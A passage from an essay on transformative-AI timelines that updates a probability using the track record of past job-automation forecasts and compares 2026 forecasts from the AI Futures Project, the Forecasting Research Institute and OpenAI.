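The evidence is that 3 of the 15 forecasts of change scored earlier came true. The update depends on how often such forecasts would come true if transformative AI is coming by 2036 (call this rate *s*) and if it is not (*l*):

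New odds = old odds × (s/l)³ × ((1 − s)/(1 − l))¹²

Setting *l* to 20% matches the record, and 25% seems reasonable for *s*, because 12 of the 15 deadlines fell in or before 2021, when even a world on course for transformative AI by 2036 did not yet have good language models. The odds start at 0.30/0.70, or 0.43. Multiplying them by 0.90 to account for the record gives 0.39, or a probability of 28%.

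The table shows the result for other starting points and other values of *s*.

| Forecasts that come true if transformative AI is near (*s*) | Record multiplies odds by | Starting at 10% | Starting at 30% | Starting at 60% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.90 | 9% | 28% | 57% |
| 30% | 0.68 | 7% | 23% | 50% |
| 40% | 0.25 | 3% | 10% | 28% |

How much the record matters depends on *s*. If *s* is 25%, the record barely changes the starting probability. If *s* is 40%, it lowers a starting probability of 30% to 10%. But choosing 40% means assuming that past forecasts about doctors, lawyers and journalists should have done twice as well if transformative AI were only ten years away, and there is little reason to think so.

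The formula also assumes that the 15 forecasts are independent. If they are only as informative as five independent forecasts with one success, the 40% assumption lowers the chance from 30% to 21% instead of to 10%.

The calculation has a further weakness. Under the generous reading, in which nine of the 15 forecasts came true, setting *s* at 40% and *l* at 20% would raise a 30% chance of transformative AI to over 97%. Scoring some old forecasts more leniently is not a good reason to become nearly certain of transformative AI. A more generous reading should instead raise *s* and *l* together, which again leaves the starting probability almost unchanged.

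Evidence about current AI could easily matter more. If METR's finding is twice as likely in a world where transformative AI arrives by 2036 as in one where it doesn't, the 28% probability rises to 44%. Someone who thinks the finding reflects a one-off gain might multiply the odds by only 1.2, which gives 32%.

### What forecasters were predicting in 2026

The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, made the earliest of the prominent forecasts. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) responded to METR's assessment within days in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. They calculated that AI alone was making progress at Anthropic about 1.7 times as fast, which put it five months ahead of *AI 2027*. All of them then forecast that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed development. Kokotajlo, who expected it soonest, had previously given it a 50% chance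 of arriving before 2029.

For *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed experts and superforecasters in April and May 2026 about a broader event. It asked when AI would outperform 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. Among those who assumed this would happen in the 21st century, the median expert said 2050 and the median superforecaster 2047. Without that assumption, the dates could only be later. The panel answered before AI solved the Navier–Stokes problem and METR published its assessment, so its members might give earlier dates now.

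| Forecast | Event | Date | Kind of claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | A company would do better with only AI researchers than with the best human ones and no AI | Probably 2027 | Capability |
| Kokotajlo and colleagues, April 2026 | A company would rather lay off its software engineers than stop using AI to code | Mid-2028 (Kokotajlo's median) | Capability |
| OpenAI, September 2026 | An automated AI researcher that works under human supervision | March 2028 | Capability, a target rather than a forecast |
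| Forecasting Research Institute, June 2026 | AI beats top professionals in all mainly non-physical occupations | 2047 (superforecasters), 2050 (experts) | Capability |

None of these is a forecast of transformative AI as defined here, since none requires the economy or society to change. They aren't claims about employment either. Two mention dismissing staff, but only as something a company would prefer and might not do.

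The first and last rows are 20 years apart partly because they forecast different events. An AI that is excellent at AI research might still be worse than a good lawyer at advising a client. But Lifland and colleagues expect such an AI to improve its successors very quickly, and anyone who agreed would not put the broader event as late as 2050. The forecasters disagree mainly about whether the speed-up in AI research will keep growing.

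Forecasters also dispute the measurements behind the early dates. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, acknowledge "huge weaknesses" in predicting the automation of coding from the length of tasks that AI can finish. Nobody knows what length would be enough, or whether any length would be. The three forecasters now prefer to extrapolate how much AI speeds up software engineers, but this method depends on the same disputed estimates of productivity.

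The 2027 forecast will be the first to come due. If "likely" means 70%, the forecast will score 0.09 if the superhuman researcher has arrived by 31 December 2027 and 0.49 if it has not. Companies probably won't dismiss all their researchers to test whether the definition has been met. A practical substitute would give an AI system and a leading human team the same open-ended research problems and equal computing power, then have reviewers compare the results without knowing which is which.
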